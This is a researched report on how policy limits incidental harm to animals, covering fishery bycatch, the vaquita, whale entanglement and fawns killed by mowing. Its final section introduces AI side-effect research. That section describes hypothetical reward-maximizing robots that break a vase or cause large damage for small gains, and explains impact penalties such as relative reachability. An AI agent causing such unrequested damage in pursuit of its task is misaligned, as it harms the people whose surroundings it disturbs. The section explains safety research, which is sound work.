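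The ban did hurt exporters somewhat. New Zealand's inshore fisheries exported 13 per cent less by volume in the year to June 2024, which the country's officials blamed on both the US ban and weaker demand from Australia. But the United States buys only about 8 per cent of New Zealand's exports of wild-caught finfish. The Philippines is much more exposed, since about 90 per cent of its blue swimming crab exports go to the United States, according to Brigada News' *US shuts door on Philippine crab exports over marine mammal compliance issues* (2026). The Philippine crab fishery is therefore a good place to study whether import bans change fishing practices, but it is also where a ban could harm people most, because thousands of workers depend on the trade. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* argues that importing countries should offer poorer exporters money and training,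 while still making market access depend on results.

The ban also applies to whole fisheries, so a careful Philippine crew can't regain market access by itself, and a crew in an approved fishery keeps its access even if it is careless. As with a shared bycatch limit, each crew gains little from its own restraint unless its government puts pressure on individual crews.

The threat of a ban had a clearer effect in Scotland, although the harm there was deliberate. Salmon farmers used to shoot seals that attacked their fish. The Fish Site reports that licence holders had shot 1,917 seals since 2011. On 1 February 2021 the government stopped granting licences for the protection of fisheries and fish farms, the reason for most earlier licences, according to the Scottish Government's *Seal licensing system*. The Ferret reported that ministers acted to save exports to the United States worth £180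 million. The government says the US rules informed its decision, but that it also wanted to improve seal welfare. Ministers could end this killing by refusing licences, but they have no equally simple way to stop nets from catching dolphins by accident.

### Attitudes or incentives?

Decades of pressure might have changed what fishers think as well as what they stand to lose. If so, a skipper who has come to care about dolphins or albatrosses, unlike one who acts only to avoid losses, should go on sparing them when nobody is watching and no buyer objects.

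The evidence mostly favours incentives over goodwill as an explanation. Satellite tracks suggest that some longline crews set their hooks at night mainly when an observer is aboard. In Alaska, some bycatch rates gradually rose again after the sense of urgency faded. Even voluntary adoption is weak evidence of goodwill, because the devices that spread fastest without a law, the Medina panel and the streamer line, also saved crews time or bait.

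The boats that catch Pacific whiting for floating factories formed a cooperative in 2011. Its annual reports record no violations of its rules for avoiding rockfish, as Holland and Martin note, although outsiders can't check the closed areas because the cooperative doesn't publish their boundaries. It seems unlikely that the crews' values changed that year, but they no longer had to race one another for fish, and they had all signed a contract to avoid bycatch.

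The restraint weakened when the incentive did. In 2012 officials declared that one species, the widow rockfish, had recovered, and the following year they nearly tripled the shore-based fleet's quota for it. By 2015 some boats were fishing for it on purpose. The crews may still have cared about the species while it was depleted, since they could reasonably stop worrying once it had recovered.

Of all these groups, tuna captains are perhaps the most likely to have really changed their norms, because most kill far fewer dolphins than their limits allow. Their restraint could be professional pride or only caution, and there are no unobserved captains to compare them with because every large vessel carries an observer.

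### Animals that attract less sympathy

Public pressure works best for animals the public already likes. The US import rule covers whales, dolphins, seals and other marine mammals but not birds, turtles or sharks. Officials judged Namibia's fisheries by their effect on mammals, so the steep fall in seabird deaths on the country's hake trawlers did not affect the judgment.

The dolphin-safe label likewise addresses harm only to dolphins. Tuna crews who don't set their nets on dolphins often set them around floating objects instead, which tends to catch more sharks and young tuna. Shoppers who buy labelled tuna may therefore be protecting dolphins while increasing the harm to these other animals.

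Fish that people eat get the least help. *Over 90 endangered fish and invertebrates are caught in industrial fisheries* contrasts the considerable progress on whales and sea turtles with the treatment of threatened seafood species. It identifies 13 threatened species in international trade, none of which was listed under the two main treaties that protect traded or migratory wildlife. In 2010 Japan and other wealthy countries with tuna fleets defeated a proposal to restrict trade in Atlantic bluefin tuna, which was then endangered.

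Television can make people care about ordinary fish too. Holland and Martin describe how, after a series of programmes by the British chef Hugh Fearnley-Whittingstall, more than 650,000 people signed a petition against throwing unwanted fish back into the sea, and the European Union adopted a ban on discards. But the campaign was mainly about waste. A discard ban makes crews bring unwanted fish ashore, and it reduces the number they kill only if landing those fish is enough of a nuisance that crews try not to catch them.

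## Why did the same remedies fail the vaquita and many whales?

Public sympathy has not saved the vaquita, the world's smallest porpoise, which lives only in the upper Gulf of California, off north-western Mexico. Vaquitas drown in gillnets that crews set for shrimp and fish from small open boats called pangas. Mexico has tried safer gear, patrols, criminal penalties and payments to fishers, and the United States has restricted seafood imports from the area. There may now be only about ten left.

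### From 567 to about ten

The figures up to 2018 come from *An Economic Perspective on Policies to Save the Vaquita* (Sanjurjo-Rivera, Mesnick and colleagues, 2021), and the later ones from *Vaquita Research Campaign 2025* (Cárdenas-Hinojosa, Rojas-Bracho and colleagues, 2025).

| Year | Vaquitas (plausible range) | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 567 (177–1,073) | Mexico had banned gillnets meant for totoaba, a large fish |
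| 2008 | 245 (68–884) | Mexico had begun to buy out fishing licences |
| 2015 | 59 (22–145) | Mexico had extended its ban to about 13,000 square kilometres |
| 2018 | Fewer than 19 | Mexico had made the gillnet ban permanent |
| 2023 | 8–12 seen | The navy had sunk concrete blocks that snag nets |
| 2024 | 6–8 seen | |
| 2025 | 7–10 seen | |

The figures since 2023 are minimum counts. After each survey, experts judged from the notes and photographs how many different animals the observers had seen. The observers may have missed several in 2025, because wind and swell during much of that survey left them only about a 20 per cent chance of spotting a vaquita directly in the ship's path. According to *Conanp reporta avistamiento de tres vaquitas marinas; no pudieron fotografiarlas* (Carrasco, 2026), a training campaign in 2026 produced three brief sightings and no photographs. That is too little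 for a new estimate.

Shrimp fishing caused most of the vaquita's decline until about 2010, according to *World Wildlife Conference*, published by the US environmental group NRDC, but few crews can have noticed. The population shrank by about 29 animals a year between 1997 and 2008, so, allowing for births, the nets probably killed 30 to 45 a year. If the fleet then had 876 boats, the number registered in 2015, the average crew drowned one vaquita every 20 to 30 years.

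A limit for each boat would have been useless, because a careless crew could easily go a decade without killing a vaquita. With 245 animals, the US formula in the section on limits would have allowed the whole fleet at most about one death every two years, assuming the same growth rate as in that section's example and the usual recovery factor for endangered species. The safe number of gillnets in the vaquita's habitat was therefore close to zero.

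### Paying crews to stop

Mexico spent about $145 million on protecting the vaquita between 2007 and 2018. Of this, $122 million went to compensation for not fishing, $12.7 million to buying licences from fishers and helping them start other businesses, and only $10.4 million to alternative gear and markets for what it caught.

The buy-outs were generous at first. In 2008 the government paid $59,701, when a panga made a profit of roughly $2,200 to $2,700 a year from shrimp. By 2010 the payment had fallen to $31,750, and hardly anyone took it. Owners with several licences were the most likely to join, while those with only one preferred to keep it. Sanjurjo-Rivera and colleagues report that fishing effort rose despite the buy-outs, because crews used longer gillnets.

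In 2015 the government suspended small-scale fishing across the enlarged ban area. The rule formally covered only gillnets and longlines, but in practice it also stopped crews from using the safer gear developed to replace gillnets, so fishers who had switched were no better off than those who hadn't.

Compensation cost $109 million from 2015 to 2018, and one analysis found that 13 people had received a fifth of the money. Even if the money had been shared fairly, paying people for lost income would not have made poaching less profitable unless poachers stood to lose the payments, and the authorities caught few poachers. The payments ended after a new government took office in December 2018.

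### The price of a swim bladder

By then many crews were fishing for totoaba, a fish worth much more than shrimp. Buyers in China prize its swim bladder, the gas-filled organ that keeps the fish afloat, as a traditional medicine, a gift and an investment. Mexico banned totoaba fishing in 1975, but poaching surged in the early 2010s as Chinese incomes rose. Totoaba can grow to 2 metres and more than 100 kilograms. A vaquita is about the size of a large totoaba, so a net that holds one will also hold the other.

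Sanjurjo-Rivera and colleagues give these prices per kilogram:

| Product | Price |
|---|---|
| Blue shrimp, paid to the fisher | About $12 |
| Totoaba swim bladder, paid to the fisher | $3,500–$8,500 |
| Dried totoaba swim bladder, in southern China | $20,000–$80,000 or more |

Even at the lowest price, a kilogram of swim bladder was worth more to a crew than a year's profit from shrimp. One fisher reported earning $116,000 in a day. Prices may have fallen since then, as *World's Rarest Porpoise Battles Extinction As Mexico Shrinks Protected Area* (Martinez and Morland, 2026) says a bladder can fetch up to $10,000 in Asia.

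The expected penalty for poaching totoaba was far too small to outweigh the profit. Poaching was a minor offence until April 2017, when Mexico made it a serious crime punishable by prison. But only 10 to 13 per cent of arrests led to a criminal sanction, and there were no convictions between December 2018 and the end of 2019.

Suppose a poacher has a 5 per cent chance of arrest on each trip (an invented figure) and courts punish 12 per cent of those arrested. The chance of punishment is then 0.6 per cent a trip, so the punishment would have to be as bad as losing more than $580,000 to outweigh $3,500 worth of swim bladder.

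Criminal groups made poaching even harder to stop by supplying gear and covering some of the costs, which left some fishers in debt to them.

Trade sanctions mostly hurt the wrong people. In 2018, after conservation groups sued, the United States banned imports of seafood caught with gillnets in the vaquita's range. At first it still accepted seafood caught there with safer gear, but in 2020 it withdrew that exception because Mexico wasn't enforcing its own rules. Crews who had switched gear then lost the American market too, while totoaba poachers were unaffected because their buyers were already breaking the law.

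Sanctions can also work by pressuring a government, as they did in the tuna fishery. The international body that regulates wildlife trade threatened to restrict Mexico's exports of more than 2,000 species. NRDC argues that Mexico often announced plans to head off such threats while its fisheries agency, Conapesca, worked to undermine those plans. This is a campaigner's view, and it is harder to check because Conapesca has sealed all its information on the vaquita for 12 years, according to Méndez (2026), in *Día Internacional de la Vaquita Marina, nada que celebrar*.

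### Concrete blocks with hooks

Between October 2016 and March 2020, the navy, conservation groups and local fishers pulled about 1,600 gillnets out of the vaquita's habitat, more than one a day, but crews kept setting more. According to a news article reposted by the Wyland Foundation (2023), researchers in 2021 saw over 100 boats in the "zero tolerance area", a patch of about 12 by 24 kilometres where most of the remaining vaquitas live and where no boat should have been.

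In 2022 the navy sank 193 concrete blocks there, with hooks that stick out and tangle gillnets. It added blocks to an adjoining area in 2023 and worked more closely with the conservation group Sea Shepherd, whose ships look for nets. Cárdenas-Hinojosa and colleagues report that the number of pangas in the zone fell by more than 90 per cent over the next three fishing seasons. The blocks and the patrols arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. But the blocks have an advantage where courts rarely punish anyone, because a crew that sets a net on them is likely to lose it even without an arrest or a trial.

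It is less clear how many vaquitas the blocks have saved. The population had been falling by about 45 per cent a year, and recent surveys show no sign of a decline on that scale. But surveys in 2019 and 2021, before there were any blocks and while poachers were still active, had already suggested that the decline had slowed or stopped. The last vaquitas may be unusually good at avoiding nets, but this is only a guess.

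The protected zone is also small. With its extension, it covers 12 per cent of the area vaquitas used in 2015, and a fifth of the sightings in 2025 were outside it. Cárdenas-Hinojosa and colleagues want immediate protection for the waters to the north-west, where they saw and heard vaquitas. They are optimistic about recovery if deaths in gillnets stop, because the animals look healthy and are still having calves.

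### Mexico shrinks the ban

On 14 October 2026 Mexico cut its gillnet ban area by 86 per cent, from 11,106 to 1,562 square kilometres. EIA's *Mexico’s plan to slash vaquita porpoise protected habitat would be a disaster* reports that the environment ministry said the cut would benefit shrimp and clam fishers when it proposed it in February. President Claudia Sheinbaum defended the final rule as a way to protect wildlife while letting fishers earn a decent living.

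Lorenzo Rojas-Bracho, who chairs the international committee for the vaquita's recovery and took part in the 2025 survey, made a stronger argument in Aristegui Noticias' *La ciencia detrás de la reducción del área de la vaquita marina* (2026). He says critics confuse the area protected on paper with real protection. Much of the old area has no recent records of vaquitas, and patrols can't cover all of it. He compares the task to looking for a lost ring in the room where you dropped it.

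He is right that the large ban achieved little, since poachers were fishing at its center in 2021. The new area is also still more than five times the size of the zero tolerance area. But a smaller ban helps only if the government enforces it. Gerardo Ceballos, a biologist at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, told Martinez and Morland that Mexico lacks the technical and logistical capacity to do so.

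Some details of the rule support the critics. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Mexico Eviscerates Vaquita Protections* (2026), boats may now cross the zero tolerance area through a corridor about 350 metres wide, which could give poachers an excuse to be there. The rule also shortens the nightly fishing ban by three hours. Satellite tracking of boats, which Rojas-Bracho's plan badly needs, won't become compulsory for another 12 months.

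The government may already have given way again. On 18 October, Méndez (2026) reported in *¡Ganan los pescadores!, se reduce más el polígono de protección de vaquita* that, after pressure from fishers in the port of San Felipe, crews would be able to use gillnets throughout the Vaquita Refuge. The zero tolerance area lies inside that refuge, so gillnets could return to the place where Rojas-Bracho wants to concentrate protection. Méndez's account needs confirmation, since Aristegui Noticias still gave the figure of 1,562 square kilometres the next day.

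### Whales caught in rope

On the US West Coast, whales get caught in the lines that connect fishing pots on the seabed to buoys at the surface. A caught whale may drag the gear away and suffer serious injury or die. Center for Biological Diversity's *New Federal Rules Fall Short on Protecting West Coast Whales From Entanglements* (2026) cites government figures of 33 entangled whales in 2025, 30 of them humpbacks. By late September 2026 the preliminary count was 37 humpbacks, the most since 2016.

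The rise doesn't necessarily mean crews have become more careless. Warm water offshore can squeeze the whales' feeding grounds towards the coast, where more of the gear is. A growing whale population or more people looking for entangled whales could also raise the count. But the count leaves out entangled whales that nobody saw.

It is hard to find out whose gear caught a whale. Crews leave pots unattended, so an observer or a camera on the boat would usually miss the entanglement. By the time somebody spots the whale, it may have swum far away and lost the buoy, and one length of rope looks much like another. Researchers had the same problem with the unmarked hooks they found in albatross colonies. A skipper may not know that his missing gear is on a whale, and his chance of being held responsible is close to zero.

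On 9 October 2026, NOAA Fisheries published new rules for the West Coast fishery that catches sablefish in pots. Crews must mark their lines more clearly and use less line near the surface. They may also mark a set of pots with one vertical line instead of two. The agency's advisory team on whale entanglements had recommended these measures in April.

There is a good case for marking rope, because officials need to know which fisheries are entangling whales to decide which ones to restrict. Critics object that marked rope is just as dangerous to a whale as unmarked rope. Ben Grundy-Hawley of the Center for Biological Diversity says it makes no sense to try to stop entanglements without reducing the amount of line in the water. The single-line option could reduce it, but a crew that takes it loses its backup for finding and hauling the pots, so many may prefer to keep both lines.

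The sablefish fishery accounts for only three of the whales known to have been entangled in 2026. Even if the rules prevented all such cases, the recorded total would barely change. Better marking could make the sablefish fishery look worse at first, because officials could trace more entanglements to it.

### What the successful fisheries had

Tuna and longline crews could protect dolphins and albatrosses and still catch as many fish, but the gillnet crews had no such option. Sanjurjo-Rivera and colleagues conclude that nothing has replaced the gillnet in the upper Gulf, and there is no good data on whether fishing without one would be profitable. A legal replacement would have to compete with the totoaba trade as well as with shrimp nets.

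The tuna fleet was also much easier to watch. Its observers cost about $1,500 a trip in 2024, a small expense for a large tuna vessel but more than half of what a panga used to make from shrimp in a year. And totoaba poachers don't sell through any company like the big American tuna canners.

The tuna industry also had time to learn, because hundreds of thousands of dolphins were still alive when captains and officials worked out what to do. The vaquita population was never large enough to survive three decades of trial and error.

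Whales on the West Coast are in a better position than the vaquita because the crews whose gear entangles them fish legally and sell to ordinary buyers. But there is no reliable way to trace an entangled whale to a particular boat, so neither a fine nor a per-vessel limit would give a skipper much reason to use less rope.

### Protection that depends on the government

A government can also withdraw protection that works. Mexico's smaller gillnet ban and the US reversals on accidental killing are examples. A less clear example is the set of reforms NOAA Fisheries announced in September 2026 to support a presidential order on the competitiveness of American seafood. In its summary of *Advancing Agency-Level Reforms to Restore American Seafood Competitiveness* (2026), the agency promises to clear "bureaucratic barriers" but doesn't name any bycatch rule for removal. It is too early to call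 the reforms a rollback of bycatch protection, especially as the agency issued the new whale rules five weeks later.

Some measures are harder to undo. Streamer lines save bait, so Alaskan longliners have a reason to keep using them even if the government stops requiring them. The concrete blocks in the Gulf of California will stay on the seabed until someone lifts them, although poachers may find ways around them if the patrols stop.

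## What protected animals in the path of mowers and harvesters?

On most farmland, nobody counts the animals that mowers and harvesters kill. Even so, some European farmers now delay cutting hay to protect birds, or wait for volunteers to search a meadow for young deer before mowing, but hardly anyone takes such precautions for mice in wheat fields.

Mowers are most dangerous to animals that hide. For the first weeks of its life, a roe deer fawn responds to danger by pressing itself into the grass and keeping still, according to *Drohnen retten schweizweit 7590 Rehkitze vor dem Mähertod*, from the Swiss broadcaster SRF. This protects it from predators but not from a mower, because the driver can't see it.

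Corncrakes are small brown birds that winter in Africa and nest on the ground in European meadows. Their chicks can run, but they avoid open ground. If a farmer mows from the edge of the field to the centre, the chicks retreat into a shrinking patch of uncut grass and die in the last few passes. Corncrake LIFE's *Project results booklet* (2026), from an EU-funded conservation project in Ireland, estimates that the country's corncrakes have declined by 90 per cent in forty years. One of the main causes was farmers' switch from hay to silage (grass cut green and fermented for fodder), which they harvest earlier and more often.

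### Mice after the harvest

Combine harvesters seem to kill few mice directly. Between 1987 and 1991 the zoologists Tew and Macdonald used traps and radio collars to follow wood mice through the harvest on three arable sites in Oxfordshire. *Field Deaths in Plant Agriculture* (2018), a review by the philosophers Fischer and Lamey, reports that 17 of 33 collared mice died. The combine killed one, and tawny owls, weasels and other predators took the other 16 because the harvest had removed the mice's cover.

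In Tew and Macdonald's own, slightly different summary, predators took 17 of 32 mice in the first week after harvest. Predators would have eaten some of those anyway, but losing more than half the mice in a week is a lot. Others left the fields, and the population there fell by 80 per cent in all.

Steven Davis combined this small study with one of rats in Hawaiian sugarcane to produce one of the two best-known estimates of animal deaths in crop fields. He assumed 25 animals per hectare and a 60 per cent death rate, which gives 15 deaths per hectare a year. Michael Archer produced the other estimate, at least 100 deaths per hectare a year for Australian grain. He assumed that a plague of 500 mice per hectare occurs every four years and that poison kills 80 per cent of them. Averaging the two estimates and applying the result to all harvested cropland in the United States gives 7.3 billion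 deaths a year, which Fischer and Lamey consider "clearly too high".

Both estimates have serious problems. Sugarcane takes two years to grow, so Davis should have halved its annual death rate. Hawaii also harvested it with unusual machinery. Archer treated a plague somewhere in a region as a plague on every farm in it. Plagues affect between 100,000 and 500,000 of Australia's 22 million hectares of grain each year, or at most 2.3 per cent. If poison kills 400 mice per hectare on that 2.3 per cent, the average over all grain land is about nine deaths per hectare. Fischer and Lamey get 1.27, but they seem to have started from a figure that Archer had already spread over four years.

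Archer's mice also don't belong in a count of incidental harm, because a farmer who puts out poison wants the mice dead.

Other evidence suggests that Davis's figure could be too low, since he counted only one species and one pass of one machine. In German fields, voles reached densities of 90 to 362 per hectare, and disc ploughing seemed to reduce their numbers by 75 per cent. But animals that disappear from a field haven't always died. When farmers in central Argentina harvested wheat and maize, grass mice became scarcer in the fields and more common along the borders, and the researchers concluded that the mice had moved.

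Fischer and Lamey found only three studies that documented animals killed by harvesting, with at most 31 deaths from machinery between them. Better data would not settle the total, because it also depends on which deaths count. Leaving out deaths from predators would reduce the death toll in Oxfordshire from 17 mice to one. Including insects could add tens of thousands of deaths per hectare, even if only a small fraction of insects can suffer. The total also depends on how to count field mice that exist only because farms feed them.

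### Searching for fawns from the air

Fawns are much easier to count than mice, and in principle easier to save. The cheapest method is to frighten them out of the field with noise, lights or smells, but this is unlikely to work on a fawn that responds to danger by lying still. *Wiesenmahd 2026* (2026), a guide from the Bavarian farmers' union (Bayerischer Bauernverband), recommends searching early in the birth season and scaring later. *No Effect of a Commercially Used Odor Repellent for Roe Deer* (2025) reports a trial in which a smell sold for this purpose made no difference. In *Rehkitzrettung mit Drohnen* (2026), Saxony's agriculture agency (LfULG) does not regard scaring devices as a safe method either.

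The main alternative is a drone with a thermal camera. *Use of aerial thermography to reduce mortality of roe deer fawns* (Cukor, Bartoška and colleagues, 2019) tested this method in the Czech Republic. A pilot and two or three helpers start at first light. The drone flies back and forth over the meadow, and a fawn appears as a warm spot. A helper catches the fawn with a net, handles it with gloves and puts it in a box in the shade. The team releases it once the farmer has finished mowing.

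The drone in the repellent trial flew 40 metres above the ground at 4 to 6 metres per second. From that height, a fawn 20 centimetres across covers about 3.5 by 3.5 pixels, just above the 3 by 3 usually recommended for reliable detection. The sun soon warms the grass, which makes fawns harder to distinguish from it. Burghardt (2025) notes in *Drohneneinsatz zur Wildtierrettung* that detection depends heavily on the difference in temperature, but that tall vegetation is no obstacle if the difference is large enough.

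At 5 metres per second, such a camera could in theory cover about 66 hectares an hour, but real teams manage far less. In Switzerland, about 800 volunteer teams searched 73,000 hectares in 7,700 team-days between April and July 2026, an average of between nine and ten hectares per team per day. Turning the drone, changing batteries, catching fawns and driving between farms all use up the short morning. Teams can save time by starting where fawns are most likely to be. *Spatial scaling in bed‐site selection by roe deer fawns*, which draws on more than 600 resting places, recommends fields near small woods, particularly when farmers have already mown the surrounding fields.

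The Swiss teams found a record 7,590 fawns, or roughly one for every ten hectares. SRF describes all of them as saved, but some would probably have survived without the drones, for example because the farmer would have searched on foot. The number found also doesn't show how many the teams missed. Swiss official statistics record an average of about 1,500 fawns killed by mowing each year, and experts think the true number is much higher. To measure the benefit properly, researchers would have to compare the number of carcasses left after mowing in fields that drones had searched and fields they had not.

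An entry-level drone costs about €3,600 and a professional one starts at about €7,000. Germany's agriculture ministry has subsidised them since 2021, offering €1.5 million in 2024 (BMEL, *Rehkitzrettung*, 2024) and €2.1 million in 2026 (Pappelbaum, *Rehkitzrettung 2026 mit Wärmebildtechnik*, 2026). The 2026 budget is enough for 700 drones at €3,000 each, which covers most of the price of a basic model. Only registered associations such as hunting and rescue clubs can apply, but their volunteers usually search for free, so farmers don't have to buy their own drones.

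### German farmers in court

German farmers also have a legal reason to call the volunteers. Under section 17 of the Animal Protection Act, killing a vertebrate without reasonable cause is a crime that carries up to three years in prison. Mowing doesn't count as a reasonable cause. Bremen's veterinary authority, LMTVet, reports in *Rehkitze und Mahd* (2026) that it has had to start criminal proceedings against farmers in recent years and that local courts have imposed four-figure fines.

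The crime requires intent, but German courts also find intent when a person sees that a death is likely and accepts it, even without wanting it. According to LMTVet, a farmer who mows without precautions meets this test if, for example, there were fawns in the same field the year before. Under the US Fish and Wildlife Service's September 2026 reading of the Endangered Species Act, by contrast, even a foreseen death is not an illegal take unless someone meant to kill or capture the animal.

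The agricultural lawyer Teppe explains in *Jagdrecht & Tierschutz* that a farmer can also lose some or all of his EU farm payments for avoidable deaths during mowing, even if he was only negligent. This loss may be larger than the fine. Farmers remain responsible when they hire a contractor. In a leaflet, Hesse's environment ministry advises farmers who ask others to search for animals to make sure the search is done correctly, and perhaps to get written confirmation (HMUELV, 2023).

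Legal demands on farmers have become stricter as drones have become common. *Bundesrechtliche Vorgaben und Harmonisierungsbedarf beim Schutz von Rehkitzen* (Felser, Protschka and colleagues, 2026), a parliamentary question from the right-wing AfD party, describes a recent case in the Bavarian town of Altötting in which a court heavily fined a farmer for not using a drone, even though he had used acoustic scaring devices. The Bavarian farmers' union says there is no general duty to use a drone, and that farmers should choose precautions to suit the field and the season. One local court's judgment doesn't bind other courts, but a cautious farmer now has good reason to arrange a drone search and keep a record of it.

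Felser and colleagues want uniform national rules, and their concern about legal uncertainty is reasonable. Roe deer are game, so anyone who moves a fawn without permission from the holder of the local hunting rights could in theory be guilty of poaching. A farmer could therefore break one law by leaving a fawn where it was and another by picking it up. Bavaria removed much of this uncertainty in April 2026. Searching with drones no longer counts as hunting when farmers there do it, and they may move an animal out of danger if they can't reach the rights holder in reasonable time.

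Liability and free drone searches probably work better together than either would alone. Suppose a farmer who takes no precautions has a 2 per cent chance of a €3,000 fine each year. His expected penalty is €60 a year, far too little to make him buy a drone but perhaps enough to make him phone a rescue club. The 2 per cent is invented, and Felser and colleagues have asked the government for the number of investigations and convictions in the past five years. Even if the search is free, the farmer has to fit his mowing around the volunteers, and he may have only a few dry days in which to cut.

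Bavaria has also banned mowing from the outside inwards on grassland of a hectare or more, except on steep slopes. An inspector can check compliance without finding a carcass, as with nets over oil pits. The ban helps animals that run away more than it helps fawns that lie still.

### Paying farmers to mow late

Ireland and Scotland have relied mainly on payments to protect corncrakes. Farmers can mow from the centre of the field outwards, so that chicks can reach the edge through standing grass. They can also mow later. Mowing outwards needs no new equipment, but it can't save eggs or chicks too young to run. Mowing later can save both, but it costs the farmer more because grass loses feeding value as it ages.

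In the first section's terms, a farmer who is paid to mow late will do so if C is less than the payment plus whatever else he gains. In Ireland, farmers in a corncrake project choose a mowing date or grazing plan, each with its own payment rate. They must also mow in a wildlife-friendly way and grow a patch of tall cover for birds that arrive early or breed late. In 2024 the project paid €400,000 to 125 participants who managed almost 1,000 hectares, according to Irish Farmers Journal's *Corncrake farmers receive €400,000 as numbers rise* (2025). That is about €3,200 each, or €400 per hectare.

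Irish Farmers Journal's *Farmers key to 20% increase in corncrake numbers* (2025) reports 281 corncrake territories in 2025, up from 233 a year earlier. The total had been as low as 161 when the project began. The article also reports that 250 farmers and landowners now manage almost 1,500 hectares for the birds. The Irish Times' *Surge in Irish corncrake numbers and in breeding territories, survey shows* (2025) adds that corncrakes have turned up in Kerry, Cork and Waterford, well away from their usual breeding areas.

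Late mowing probably contributed, because some chicks hatched as late as early August. But the project also created new habitat and protected nests, and it had no comparison group of similar farms outside the scheme. It was also expensive, with a total budget of €5.9 million, or about €49,000 for each of the 120 extra territories even if the project produced all of them.

Scotland has a longer record. *What has thirty years of conservation done for Scottish corncrakes*, by the British bird charity RSPB, describes how farmers and crofters (tenants of small farms), especially on the island of Tiree, first agreed to change their mowing without payment after local staff told them the bird was declining. This is better evidence of goodwill than most fisheries provide, because the farmers and crofters gained nothing by mowing late. Payments followed, and by the mid-1990s the measures covered well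 over half of Scotland's breeding corncrakes.

The population partly recovered, to 1,289 calling males in 2014, then dropped by a third to 866 in 2017. A later RSPB survey counted 870. RSPB's *Scottish corncrakes in decline* also reports that the payments did not extend the bird's range, because it was hard to pay farmers to manage land for corncrakes where none lived yet.

Farmers who are paid a fixed sum per hectare to delay mowing until August can't earn more by putting extra chicks in danger. Paying for each animal spared can encourage people to endanger more animals. Some Indonesian fishers, for example, responded to payments for releasing sharks and rays by catching more of them. Fieldworkers also check how participating farmers mow, according to Ireland's National Parks and Wildlife Service (NPWS 2025).

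Payments may also make farmers more honest. A farmer who could be fined for killing a rare bird has a reason to hide it, or to make his field less attractive to the species, while one who is paid for having a calling male in his field has a reason to report it.

### Why is there nothing for mice?

In Germany, the wording of the law can't explain why fawns and mice are treated differently, because section 17 covers all vertebrates, including wood mice. But the courts ask what precautions a farmer could reasonably have taken, and for mice there are hardly any. In an image taken from 40 metres up, an animal half as long as a fawn would be less than two pixels across. Even a perfect camera would be little help, because ten hectares might hold one fawn and, at Davis's density, 250 mice, too many to box before mowing.

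Farmers have a selfish reason to spare fawns, because a carcass in hay or silage can give cattle botulism, which LMTVet warns can be fatal. This is H, the operator's own loss from the harm, and it may persuade some farmers to search. But it can't be the whole explanation, since the risk is much older than drones and farmers still needed prosecutions and subsidies to prompt them. For mice in grain, H is probably negative, because mice eat the crop and a farmer may welcome the owls that hunt them.

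Sympathy also matters, as it did for dolphins. The Bremen authority says pictures of mutilated fawns disturb the public, and hundreds of volunteer teams get up before dawn to prevent such deaths. German law protects each fawn, even though hunters may legally shoot roe deer. Corncrakes, by contrast, receive help mainly because they are rare, and the Irish and Scottish schemes aim to keep a population alive. Wood mice are neither rare nor, to most people, appealing, so neither approach helps them much.

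Cost seems to explain most of the difference in method. Searching a meadow costs a German farmer little once volunteers have a drone, so the authorities can reasonably punish him for not doing it. A farmer who delays the cut loses fodder every year, so Ireland and Scotland pay for the delay. For mice, nobody has shown that any remedy is both cheap and effective. A gentler combine would have saved at most one of the 17 mice that died in Oxfordshire. Leaving strips of uncut crop as cover might have saved more, but the farmer would lose grain and might have more mice eating the crop the following year.

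## How do researchers try to limit the side effects of AI agents?

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to complete a task, such as steering a robot or sending emails. Its side effects are the changes it makes to its surroundings that are not part of the task. Early research on side effects dealt with reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes a formula for the agent's reward and the agent learns by trial and error to get as much reward as it can.

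*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical robot that earns its reward by moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because going round takes longer and the reward doesn't depend on the vase. By rewarding only the moving of the box, the designer has unintentionally made the robot indifferent to everything else in the room, so it may do a lot of damage for a tiny gain.

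The designer could subtract points for a broken vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every possible side effect in advance. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house.

Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested penalising an agent for any change to its environment, or limiting how much it may change in total. They reasoned that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to be bad than good. They also considered penalising an agent's power to cause change, which might keep a robot carrying a bucket of water out of a room full of electronics. But the best-known measure of such power depends on how precisely the agent can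 control what happens, not how much is at stake, so it rates a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes no higher than a light switch.

### Charging for lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write an impact penalty in this general form:

total reward = task reward − β × d

Here d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized. With a suitable β, a robot will walk round a vase but still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty.

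The simplest choice for d is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. This works badly because the penalty reaches its maximum after one irreversible act, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small grid worlds for testing agents, includes a puzzle in which a box blocks the agent's path. The agent can push the box to the side, where it can still be moved, or take a shorter route that pushes it into a corner, where it gets stuck. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting position, so agents trained with the simple penalty took the shorter one.

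Relative reachability solves this by counting how many options the agent has destroyed:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

A state is one complete arrangement of the world. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get from one state to another and 0 if it can't. Another version lowers R for states that take longer to reach.

In a hypothetical example, a robot has to cross a grid of three by three squares, from the middle of the left edge to the middle of the right edge, with a vase in the center square. It earns 10 points for arriving and loses 1 for each move. The straight route takes two moves and scores 8, but it breaks the vase. The detour around the vase takes four moves and scores 6. Without a penalty for side effects, the robot takes the straight route and breaks the vase.

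The robot can stand on any of the other eight squares while the vase is whole, and on all nine once the vase is broken, which makes 17 states. A robot that has spared the vase can still reach all 17, but one that has broken it can reach only nine. Breaking the vase therefore gives a d of 8/17, or about 0.47, while the detour gives a d of zero. If this penalty applies once, when the vase breaks, the detour is the better choice when β is above 4.25.

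Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, consider goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and charges it for any change in how well it could pursue them:

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × (sum of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|) ÷ (sum of Qᵢ(nothing))

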